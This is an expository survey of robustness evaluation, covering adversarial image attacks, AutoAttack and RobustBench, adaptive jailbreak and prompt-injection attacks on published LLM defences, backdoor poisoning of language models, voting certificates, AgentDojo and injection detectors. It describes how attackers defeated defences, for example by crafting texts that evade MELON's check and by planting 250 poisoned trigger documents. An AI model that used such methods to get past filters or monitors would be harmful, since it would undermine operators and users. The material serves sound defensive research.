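Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly. Attack 1 succeeds on 400 of the 900. Attack 2 succeeds on 350, including 150 on which attack 1 failed. Together they succeed on 550 images. The classifier still labels 350 of the 1,000 correctly under both attacks, so its measured robust accuracy is 35%.

A tester who instead averages the accuracy under attack 1 (50%) and attack 2 (55%) gets 52.5%. This is the expected accuracy against an attacker who picks one of the two attacks by coin toss and never tries the other. Adding a third attack that never fools the classifier would raise the average to 65% without making the classifier any more robust, while the worst-case figure would stay at 35%. Croce and colleagues list averaging over attacks among the shortcomings of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark.

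In an example from the software instructions that Croce and colleagues publish, a model labelled 46 of 50 images correctly. A version of PGD succeeded on 19 of those 46, and a second version with a different loss succeeded on one of the remaining 27, which lowered robust accuracy from 54% to 52%. With only 50 images, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, and the same model scores 59.53% on the leaderboard even though the attacks there are stronger. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound for the images tested, but it is a useful estimate for other images only when the test set is large.

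### Defences that hid their gradients

Around 2018, many proposed defences seemed to withstand PGD because it could not get a useful gradient from them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that were claimed to resist white-box attacks and had been accepted at a leading machine learning conference that year. Seven relied on this effect, known as obfuscated gradients. The paper's new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially, within the limits that each original paper had set for its attacker.

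The researchers found three ways in which a defence can spoil the gradient, and devised an attack technique for each.

| Cause | Example | Attack technique |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | The defence applies an operation with no usable derivative | Substitute a smooth approximation when computing the gradient |
| Stochastic gradients | The defence alters each image at random before classifying it | Average the gradient over many random alterations |
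| Exploding or vanishing gradients | The defence runs the image through a long computational loop | Rewrite the problem in variables that avoid the loop |

For example, a defence might round every brightness value to the nearest of 16 levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The classifier behind the rounding step may be as easy to fool as before. If g is the rounding step and g(x) is close to x, the attacker runs the full system forwards but treats g as if it changed nothing when computing the gradient:

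$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\;\approx\;\nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

This technique, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, gives a slightly wrong gradient, but over many steps it is good enough to find adversarial examples.

The new attacks reduced accuracy to between 0% and 9% for six defences, though some of these were tested without the adversarial training included in the original proposals. The seventh defence retained 55% accuracy. In theory, the attack should have reduced this to 0%, but imperfections in practice made the attack fail on many images.

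Athalye and colleagues also list five signs that a gradient may be unreliable:

- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
- An attack with no limit on the change fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger limit does not make attacks more successful.

Each of the five signs would be odd if the gradient search were working well. With no limit on changes to the image, for instance, the attacker can replace it with a picture of something else, so a sound attack should always succeed. Other researchers began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was genuine. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) reject that use of the list in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They studied defences that add random noise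 inside the network, and argue that the five signs do not cover every case of obfuscation. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the signs might miss some cases.

Two of the nine defences did not depend on obfuscated gradients, and both were forms of adversarial training. In the better-known version, by Madry and colleagues, developers choose network weights θ that minimise the average loss under the worst change an attack can find:

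$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

PGD approximately solves the inner problem at every training step. Athalye and colleagues attacked this defence on CIFAR-10, a set of small images of ten kinds of object, and measured 47% accuracy. Their attacks did not invalidate the original claims. RobustBench now lists it at 44.04%. The defence is still far better than the six broken ones, but training on ℓ∞ changes gives only limited protection against other kinds of change.

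### AutoAttack and RobustBench

The attacks of 2018 were adaptive, meaning they were designed with knowledge of the defence they targeted. Designing such attacks takes an expert's time, and the results depend on the expert's skill. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, offered a standard test that needs no tuning. Their program, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each on only the images for which the earlier attacks failed.

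The first attack is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses cross-entropy. The second replaces cross-entropy with a ratio of differences between the classifier's raw scores, so that rescaling the scores does not weaken the attack. If a developer multiplies all raw scores by 1,000, every predicted label stays the same, but the probability of the chosen label becomes so close to 1 that the computer may round the gradient of cross-entropy to zero. The factor of 1,000 cancels in the ratio. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the input that produces a wrong label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only scores and random changes, so it can succeed where gradients are useless. Croce and Hein found classifiers on which some of the attacks failed badly while at least one worked well.

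RobustBench, which began in 2020, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its organisers repeat the test themselves rather than rely on developers' figures. They exclude classifiers with zero gradients, random behaviour or an optimisation loop, since no standard attack gives reliable results on them. These exclusions, which closely match the three kinds of obfuscation identified in 2018, make the ranking more trustworthy. But a developer whose defence uses randomness gets no score, and Croce and colleagues concede that this may bias the leaderboard.

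In copies of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 rankings from April 2026 and the ImageNet ranking from May 2026, the leading models had these scores:

| Images | Limit (ℓ∞) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 categories | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 categories | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 categories | 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 66.56% in 2021. The current leader was trained with 300 million extra synthetic images. No CIFAR-10 entry is dated later than 2024, so the ranking has hardly changed for two years. An attacker can still fool the best model on more than a quarter of images. At the bottom of the ranking, four defences from 2019 and 2020 have robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%, with clean accuracies of 89% to 94%. An ordinary model with no defence scores 94.78% on clean images and 0%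 under attack.

RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks and lists the lowest known accuracy beside the AutoAttack figure. For most entries, the two figures are equal or nearly equal. In the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 rankings, several of the larger differences are for models that developers made by adding a component to an existing robust model. These components include MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations inside the network, and the neural ODE block, a layer that solves a differential equation.

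| Addition and existing model | Existing model alone | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, first-ranked CIFAR-10 model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, fourth-ranked CIFAR-10 model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, first-ranked CIFAR-100 model | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 model from 2021 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

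In all four cases, robustness appears to improve by one to five points under AutoAttack alone, but a stronger attack eliminates the gain. For MeanSparse, the attackers used the approximation technique from 2018. For the neural ODE block, they built adversarial examples against the existing model and transferred them to the new one. The table shows that a gain of two points under a fixed test is weak evidence of better robustness. It does not prove that the additions reduced robustness, because the existing models may not have been attacked as thoroughly.

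*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects to the benchmark's threat model. It argues that 8/255 is unrealistically large, since even simple detectors can spot nearly all of AutoAttack's images, and that AutoAttack becomes less effective as image resolution rises. A detector could stop this attack, but AutoAttack makes no attempt to avoid detection, and Nasr and colleagues point to earlier work in which attackers fooled a classifier and its detector together. A fair test would let the attacker target both. AutoAttack is still the usual test. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), which proposes a new defence, describes it as widely considered the most reliable benchmark.

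### The cost in clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, but papers on defences rarely report by how much. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary models. The gap for each robust model is its clean accuracy minus the ordinary model's, so a negative gap means the robust model is less accurate. The table gives average gaps in percentage points.

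| Images and limit | Robust models | Same or similar architecture | Same architecture only | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | −7.6 | −7.9 | −12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | −3.5 | −4.0 | −7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | −17.5 | −14.0 | −29.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 | −8.5 | −17.9 |

The comparison with the same architecture comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training, but the robust and ordinary models may still differ in training data and other details of training. Only 90 models had an exact match. For 94 others, Bunzel used the published accuracy of a related architecture. Two more had no match.

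The choice of comparison can hide most of the accuracy lost by making a model robust. The leading robust ImageNet model has 78.62% clean accuracy and the ordinary model that RobustBench lists has 76.52%, but the ordinary model is a much smaller and older network. The best ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison reaches 91.0%. To measure the loss for a particular product, a developer should train the same network on the same data with and without the defence.

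Averages over all 186 models include early and weak defences, but even the most robust models are less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary model. The ten most robust models on CIFAR-10 trail it by an average of 5.9 points, and those on CIFAR-100 by 21.2. Bunzel ranks models by AutoAttack alone, so the MeanSparse model comes first in that list with 75.28%, although an adaptive attack has since reduced its score. Developers can also accept less robustness in return for higher clean accuracy. One CIFAR-10 system that mixes an ordinary network with a robust one has 95.23% clean and 68.06% robust accuracy. Compared with the leading model, it gains 1.6 points on clean images and loses 5.7 under attack.

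Adversarial training may reduce more than clean accuracy. In a test that Croce and colleagues publish with their software, an ordinary CIFAR-10 model correctly labelled 74.4% of images in heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained models labelled between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. They add that adversarial training helps on average across many types of corruption. *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (Spratling, 2023) cites findings that robust models can be less sensitive to changes that alter an object's category. Robust models can also be worse at rejecting objects from unknown categories.

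Whether the trade is worthwhile depends partly on how often attacks occur. Suppose a defence costs c points of clean accuracy and adds r points of robust accuracy, and a share a of all images comes from an attacker. The defended model makes fewer mistakes overall if

$$a>\frac{c}{c+r}.$$

Of the two invented hospital classifiers, B has clean accuracy 5 points lower than A's and robust accuracy 48 points higher. B therefore makes fewer mistakes than A at the first hospital if more than about 9% of the images there are under attack. The formula applies when all mistakes are equally harmful and attackers choose typical images. If a wrong diagnosis caused by an attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the threshold falls to about 1%. An attacker who can choose among images will favour those on which B is weak, so B will be less useful than the formula implies.

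### Adaptive attacks on language models

Gradient search is less effective on text than on images. A pixel's brightness can change by a tiny amount, but there is nothing halfway between two words, and changing one word can alter a model's reply unpredictably. One well-known method computes gradients on the numbers the model uses to represent words, then converts the result back into words. According to Nasr and colleagues, it takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in all, to optimise about 20 short pieces of text. Many developers therefore tested their defences only against fixed lists of old attack texts, or against standard attack programs with small computing budgets.

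In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections using attacks adapted to each defence. The attacks used gradient methods, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human red teaming, in which people play the attacker. In all four methods, the attacker repeatedly proposes texts, scores the system's responses and uses the most promising texts to improve the next proposals.

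In the reinforcement learning attack, one language model writes a text to use against another, receives the defended system's response and a score, and tries again, for five rounds per session. The researchers ran 32 sessions for each test case and trained the attacking model on the results. In the evolutionary search, a language model rewrites the best texts found so far, and another model comments on and scores them.

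The percentages below are the share of test cases in which the attack succeeded, and the attacker could make many attempts on each case. Most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

| Type of defence | Defence | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Additional instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 96% with gradients, 98% with reinforcement learning |
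| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Success in every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter model | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |
| | Data Sentinel | Model carried out the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy |

Adaptive attacks often had much higher success rates than fixed ones. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that handle untrusted data, the reported attack success rate against MetaSecAlign was 2% with the benchmark's fixed attacks and 96% with the adaptive search. Many successful attack texts presented the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's task or imitated messages from the system's operator. Filters had trouble detecting these texts because they looked like ordinary instructions, and a stricter filter would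 also have blocked more harmless messages.

Knowing how a defence works can help an attacker, as attacks on MELON show. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless dummy. If the agent takes the same actions in both runs, MELON flags the data as containing an injection. Attackers who knew nothing about this check succeeded in 76% of cases. When the search program had a full description of the defence, it soon found texts that took effect only in the real run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

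For the human part of the study, the researchers held an online competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Competitors wrote texts for an agent to encounter in its data and watched its reasoning and actions live. Shorter successful texts earned more points, so competitors had a reason to keep improving attacks that already worked. They beat every challenge, with 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. On a subset where the researchers compared the two methods, the evolutionary search succeeded in 69% of cases and the competitors together succeeded in 100%. Because the human result pools the efforts of a large group, a typical person might not outperform the program.

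Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence works at all, not how much effort it takes to break. Security researchers traditionally assume that an attacker knows the design and has plenty of resources, because a weak attacker can make a poor defence look strong. Some defences do legitimately rely on the effort needed to break them. Breaking encryption, for example, would take more computation than anyone can perform. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence that falls to a cluster of graphics processors in 24 hours offers no comparable protection. Because their attackers had so much computing power, the experiments do not show how many real attackers would give up sooner. This limitation is part of a wider dispute over how strong a test attacker should be. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can still be useful against unskilled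 attackers.

Scoring is another source of error. Nasr and colleagues warn that an attack can fool the model that judges whether a reply is harmful without achieving its goal, so they checked their successful attacks by hand.

The researchers also caution against using their figures to rank the defences. They followed the original papers' test procedures as far as possible, so the tasks and the definition of success differ between defences. They also chose for each defence an attack they expected to work. PIGuard's 71% may mean that it is harder to defeat than MetaSecAlign, or only that the search was less well suited to PIGuard. Like any result of an attack search, 71% is a lower limit on the success rate of the best permitted attack.

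## Testing systems whose data come from several sources

Developers often combine training data from several hospitals, websites or hired annotators, because a single source is rarely large enough. Camelyon17 tests a model on images from a hospital that supplied none of its training data. A model can also fail at the hospitals it was trained on if the link between hospital and diagnosis changes. An attacker can also use any of the sources to tamper with the training data or with the documents that the finished system reads.

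### Learning the hospital instead of the condition

Suppose a model is trained to identify clinical notes that mention drug abuse. Hospital 1 supplies 500 notes from its addiction clinic, and 400 of them mention it. Hospital 2 supplies 500 randomly chosen notes, and 100 mention it. The hospitals use different headings and abbreviations, so a model could use these alone to label every note from hospital 1 "drug abuse" and every note from hospital 2 "no drug abuse". It would be right on 800 of the 1,000 notes. Its clean accuracy would also be about 80%, because held-out notes from the same collection have the same imbalance. If the hospitals later changed how they choose notes and the proportions swapped, its accuracy would fall to 20%.

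Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, call this problem confounding by provenance. With Z for the source and Y for the label, they define provenance shift as a change in P(Y|Z), the frequency of each label at each source, while the source goes on influencing both the text and the label as before. A model that relies on clues c about the source, such as abbreviations, in effect calculates

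$$P(Y\mid c)=\sum_{z}P(Y\mid Z=z)\,P(Z=z\mid c).$$

After the shift, the model can still identify which hospital a note came from, so the second factor remains accurate, but the first is out of date. In the example, half of all notes mention drug abuse both before and after the swap, and each hospital still supplies half of the notes. Staff who monitor only those two proportions would therefore not detect the shift.

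To test for the problem, evaluators vary the association between source and label and keep everything else fixed. Tan and colleagues measure the association with

$$\log_{10}\alpha=\log_{10}\frac{P(Y=1\mid Z=1)}{P(Y=1\mid Z=0)}.$$

A value of 0 means that positive cases are equally common at both sources. If Z = 1 stands for hospital 2 in the example, the ratio is 0.2/0.8 and the logarithm is about −0.6. The researchers trained all their models at that value, then drew test sets with values from −1 to 1. Half the cases in every set were positive, and half came from each source. They also kept each person's records in the same part of the data, so that a model could not score well by recognising a patient.

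The model was BERT, a small language model that developers adapt to classification tasks. The table gives worst-group accuracy at +0.6, where the training association is reversed. The last column gives results for downsampling, in which developers discard training cases until source and label are unrelated.

| Dataset | Task | Sources | Standard training | Downsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAC | Find drug abuse in clinical notes | Two medical institutions | 0.83 | 0.87 |
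| MIMIC-Location | Predict death in hospital from notes | Emergency and other admissions | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| HateSpeech | Recognise hate speech | Generated texts and a white supremacist forum | 0.51 | 0.61 |

The size of the shift predicted worst-group accuracy on the shifted data, but worst-group accuracy on clean data did not. A linear function of log α explained 86%, 94% and 97% of the variation in worst-group accuracy on the three datasets.

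Arithmetic explains much of this. The groups are evidently the two sources, since accuracy within a group of one source and one label would not depend on how often that label occurs. If a share p of the cases at source z is positive, accuracy there is

$$\mathrm{Acc}_z=p\cdot\text{sensitivity}_z+(1-p)\cdot\text{specificity}_z.$$

Suppose a classifier has 95% sensitivity and 50% specificity at hospital 1, because it predicts drug abuse for most patients there, and 50% sensitivity and 95% specificity at hospital 2. If 80% of cases are positive at hospital 1 and 20% at hospital 2, its accuracy is 86% at both. If those percentages are swapped, its accuracy falls to 59% at both. Worst-group accuracy is a lower bound only while the data within each group stay the same, and here the mix of labels within each hospital changes. Testers who score the four combinations of hospital and label separately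 would find the two 50% figures on clean data, before any shift.

The comparison between the two predictors is also uneven. The researchers varied α over a hundredfold range, but the five runs of each model differed only in their random starting points and in the sample of cases, so their clean scores were too similar to predict much. The result is good evidence that a strong clean score offers no protection, but weaker evidence that clean scores would be uninformative across very different models.

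Tan and colleagues compared standard training with 17 alternatives. Downsampling had the highest average over the three datasets, 0.65, against 0.57 for standard training. Upsampling, which repeats the rarer combinations, reached 0.64. Two methods that include balancing reached 0.62 and 0.60, and the other 13 fell between 0.56 and 0.59. Downsampling improved results even though it discards much of the data. It would cut the 1,000 notes in the example to 400, with 100 for each combination of hospital and label. On three further datasets, where the confounder was patient sex, mention of race or genre of text, downsampling raised the average from 0.38 to 0.62. Stopping training at a different point did not help, even when the researchers chose that point using the shifted test results.

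These experiments cover one small model, two sources, two labels and one direction of shift. Balancing also requires a record of where each case came from. For models that prove sensitive, Tan and colleagues recommend backdoor adjustment, which adds the source to the model's inputs and averages over it. But in their brief trial, it did worse than standard training on three of five datasets, including SHAC, where it scored 0.52 and standard training scored 0.83.

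### Poisoning experiments

An attacker can create a misleading association on purpose. In the usual experiment, researchers plant a known number of poisoned examples in the training data to teach the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only with a certain trigger. They then measure three shares:

- Clean accuracy is how often the model behaves normally without the trigger.
- Attack success rate is how often it shows the hidden behaviour with the trigger.
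- Near-trigger accuracy is how often it behaves normally when it meets a similar but different phrase.

An attacker wants all three to be high, because a backdoor that appears at random would soon attract attention.

Earlier researchers usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. That assumption makes large models look safer, because they train on far more text and the attacker would have to poison more of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a common rule for efficient training. They also trained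 models of the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each training set and used three random starts for each combination, which made 72 models in total.

Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

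For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. An attacker who needed 0.1%, the share in one earlier study, would need to place about 155,000 documents of the same length. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not make the attack less effective.

The same pattern appeared with other behaviours. Souly and colleagues continued training the 6.9-billion-parameter model Pythia and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, and hardly on their share of the data. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success, while clean accuracy and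 near-trigger accuracy stayed high. In a safety test without the trigger, the model would therefore have refused harmful requests as it should.

Like any attack search, the study can only set an upper limit on how many documents an attacker needs. For this kind of gibberish backdoor, that limit is 250. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 100 better ones might succeed. The study did not try a backdoor that makes an agent take a complicated harmful action, which might need more examples. It also did not test whether backdoors planted in early training survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When the researchers trained Pythia further on clean text, the German backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that varied with how they had planted it.

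### Certificates by partition and vote

A developer who does not know what the poison looks like can still limit the influence of each training example. Deep Partition Aggregation, a method by Levine and Feizi, divides the training data into separate parts, called shards, and trains one model on each. The models then vote on every answer. A poisoned example lies in only one shard, so it can corrupt only one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has V₁ votes and the runner-up V₂, the answer cannot change under any k poisoned examples as long as

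$$V_1-V_2\ge 2k+1.$$

Suppose nine models vote on a clinical note, and seven answer "drug abuse" while two answer "none". The gap is 5, so the result is certified for k = 2, meaning that two corrupted votes would still leave a majority of 5 to 4, but a third would reverse it. The proof needs no assumption about the attacker's skill, and it holds even if the poison is already in the data. However, it guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can also be certified if seven models make the same mistake for reasons unrelated to an attack.

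*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends the method to models that write text. These models choose each token based on the ones before it, so changing one token can alter everything that follows, and a certificate for a single token means little. A reply can also change in many harmless ways. The paper therefore distinguishes stability, where the attacker cannot change the output at all, from validity, where the attacker cannot make the model produce a particular harmful output.

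In the following example, nine models vote on which tool an agent should call:

| Tool call | Original votes | After one poisoned example | After three poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read calendar | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Search email | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| List files | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Transfer money | 0 | 0 | 3 |

One poisoned example is enough to make the agent search the email instead of reading the calendar, so the output is not stable. Making it transfer money takes three poisoned examples, because each can change only one vote and changing two would not put the transfer ahead of its strongest rival. Ghitu and Wicker's program, Targeted Partition Aggregation, calculates this minimum for any chosen target. For a longer text, all the models vote on one token at a time, adding each winner to the text before the next vote. A passage has the same certificate as its weakest token.

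For the largest test, the researchers divided 50,000 examples of tool calls into 500 shards of 100 and fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on each. They treated every valid call other than the system's own as harmful. The median certificate covered 249 poisoned examples, about 0.5% of the data. This is the maximum possible with 500 votes and requires all 500 models to agree. The system chose the correct tool in 67% of cases, compared with 40% for the same model without fine-tuning. Each answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Training only the last three layers made the system about six times faster but reduced accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

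All 500 models started from the same pretrained model. An attacker who poisoned that model's original training data could corrupt every vote at once, so the certificate covers only the fine-tuning examples. It does not apply to the attack that Souly and colleagues carried out during early training.

Certificates for free text are much shorter. With 20 shards, the formula allows k to be at most 9. For OLMo-1B, one of the three models, simple voting guaranteed that on average the first 6.1 tokens of a reply would stay the same with one poisoned example, and the first 0.5 tokens with nine. The guarantees against a chosen harmful reply were longer, at 20.8 and 9.2 tokens.

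Voting may protect better in practice than has been proven. Ghitu and Wicker used an existing attack to poison 10% of the data, far above what 20 shards can withstand in the worst case. In the most vulnerable case, voting lowered the attack success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%. But the attack was not designed to defeat a vote, so this result is weak evidence of how well voting would work against an attacker who knows of the defence.

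### Instructions and documents in one context

After training, a language model receives text from several sources at once. An AI office assistant's context, the text it works from, can contain the developer's rules, the user's request and an email from a stranger. Conventional software can accept commands and data through separate channels, but a language model receives both in one sequence of tokens. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AgentDojo* that the model has no formal way to tell instructions from data. Developers can mark the boundaries or train the model to give the user's words more weight, but these measures only make the model more likely to respect the difference and do not guarantee that it will.

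The survey by Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, explains why agents are more exposed than chatbots. Agents routinely read web pages, emails and database records, any of which can contain an injection. A person can check and ignore a chatbot's false statement, but an agent may act on the same error before anyone sees it. To reduce these risks, some developers change the system around the model rather than the model itself. For example, they may require several independent sources to support an action or, as in a design called CaMeL, keep untrusted text away from the part that plans.

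### How AgentDojo measures security and usefulness

AgentDojo, a widely used test of prompt injection, simulates four settings and gives the agent 74 tools to read and change what is in them. A user task might be to pay a bill described in a file. An injection task is the attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting.

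| Setting | User tasks | Injection tasks | Attack cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

These numbers are from the first version. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the benchmark now has more than 900 cases.

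In each case, the benchmark places the attacker's text where a stranger could realistically have put it, such as in an email, and where the agent is likely to read it during the user's task. After the agent finishes, short programs compare the accounts, calendars and messages with their earlier state to check whether the money moved or the appointment exists. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using another language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

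They report three measures:

- Utility without attack is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody interferes.
- Utility under attack is the share of attack cases in which it completes the user's task and does nothing for the attacker.
- Attack success rate is the share of attack cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

If testers try several attacks on a case, they count it as a success for the attacker when any of them works. The last two measures need not add up to 100%, because an agent can fail the user without helping the attacker. The figures below are invented.

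| Agent | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80% | 55% | 30% |
| Blocks every tool call | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stops work whenever it detects an injection | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Removes most injections and continues | 77% | 70% | 6% |

No attack succeeds against the agent that blocks every tool call, but it is useless because all of these tasks require tools. The third agent looks excellent if the tester leaves out utility under attack, but anybody could stop its work by sending an email that contains an obvious injection. Only the last agent does reasonably well on all three measures, and a buyer still has to decide whether avoiding 24 points of attack success is worth losing 3 points of ordinary usefulness. The answer will differ between an agent that can move money and one that only drafts summaries.

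A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent followed the injection but wasn't capable enough to complete the attacker's task. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones failed in this way. AgentDojo therefore also tests the agent on each injection task as an ordinary user request. If an agent can complete only 40% of these tasks when the user asks, an attack success rate of 20% means that the attacker succeeded at about half of what the agent could do.

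Small differences between the two utility figures need careful interpretation because the figures weight the settings differently. Banking supplies 16% of the user tasks but 23% of the attack cases, so an agent that is unusually good or bad at banking would get two different figures even if the injections had no effect. The 629 cases are also less informative than 629 separate tasks, since a banking task that the agent cannot do counts as nine failures.

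The attacks supplied with AgentDojo are fixed, and the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues succeeded far more often on the same benchmark. Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that others could add adaptive attacks, including ones that learn from the agent's replies. A low attack success rate means little without a description of the attacks used.

*StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, in which third-party text can also contain helpful instructions that the agent needs for its task. For example, if a user asks an agent to set up a program as its web page describes, the agent has to follow the page's instructions. A defence that ignores every outside instruction would fail such tasks, even if it did well on tests where outside text contained only facts and attacks.

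### Detectors that reject harmless text

Many developers place a detector in front of the model to block suspicious text. AgentDojo tests the whole system, so it counts an injection that the detector blocked the same as one that the model ignored. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested seven detectors without the rest of the system, to count missed attacks and wrongly blocked texts separately. Shire and Kim trained three of the detectors, one based on word frequencies and two small language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa.

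Developers usually report F1, which combines precision P, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall R, the share of attacks that the detector catches:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

On ordinary test data, all three had an F1 above 0.96. The other rows show what this figure leaves out.

| Test | Word frequencies | DistilBERT | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on ordinary test data | 0.966 | 0.983 | 0.988 |
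| Ordinary harmless texts blocked | 5.1% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Harmless security-related texts blocked, from public collections | 46.2% | 46.1% | 31.4% |
| Harmless security-related texts blocked, written for the test | 33.2% | 48.4% | 48.1% |
| Harmless texts in a changed format blocked | 79.2% | 78.3% | 81.1% |
| Disguised attacks caught | 96.5% | 98.8% | 98.7% |

A harmless request for help writing rules that resist manipulation shares much of its vocabulary with an attack. The word-frequency detector gave one such request an 85% probability of being an injection. Shire and Kim chose these texts because they were likely to cause trouble, so 31% is closer to the rate that a security team or language model developer might experience than to the share of normal traffic DeBERTa would block. Two annotators agreed on whether a text was harmless in 199 of 200 sampled cases, so mislabelled texts do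 not explain the result.

Moving the alarm threshold did not solve the problem. The researchers tried every threshold for each detector, but none gave an F1 of at least 0.95 while blocking no more than 10% of the harmless security-related texts from public collections. DeBERTa's lowest blocking rate at that F1 was 22.6% on average. It made its mistakes with high confidence, and in one run it gave 32% of all the harmless security-related texts at least a 90% probability of being attacks.

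Extra training helped on only one of two sets of texts. Shire and Kim added 419 harmless examples with security vocabulary to DeBERTa's training data. DeBERTa then blocked 0.1% of the texts written for the test, down from 48.1%, but it still blocked 31.0% of the texts from public collections, down from 31.4%. A developer who wrote both the extra training examples and all the test texts would have concluded that the problem was solved.

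The source of a text seems to affect whether it is blocked, even apart from how it is phrased. DeBERTa blocked 37% of the harmless security-related texts from one public collection, 18% from another and 5% from a third. It blocked texts phrased as instructions more often in general, but a smaller effect of the source remained after the researchers allowed for this. The training data may have contributed to this effect, because Shire and Kim took the attacks and the harmless texts from different collections, and a language model had paraphrased all of the harmless ones. A detector could therefore have learned partly to recognise where a text came from, as in the example with the two hospitals.

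The three trained detectors had little trouble with disguised attacks, in which letters were replaced by similar symbols or invisible characters were inserted. They had seen the same kinds of disguise in training, so this result does not show that they would catch new kinds. Two general safety filters, PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard 3-1B, caught only 32% and 48% of the disguised attacks, respectively. They also caught only 37% and 42% of the attacks in the ordinary test, so the disguise was not the main reason for their low detection rates.

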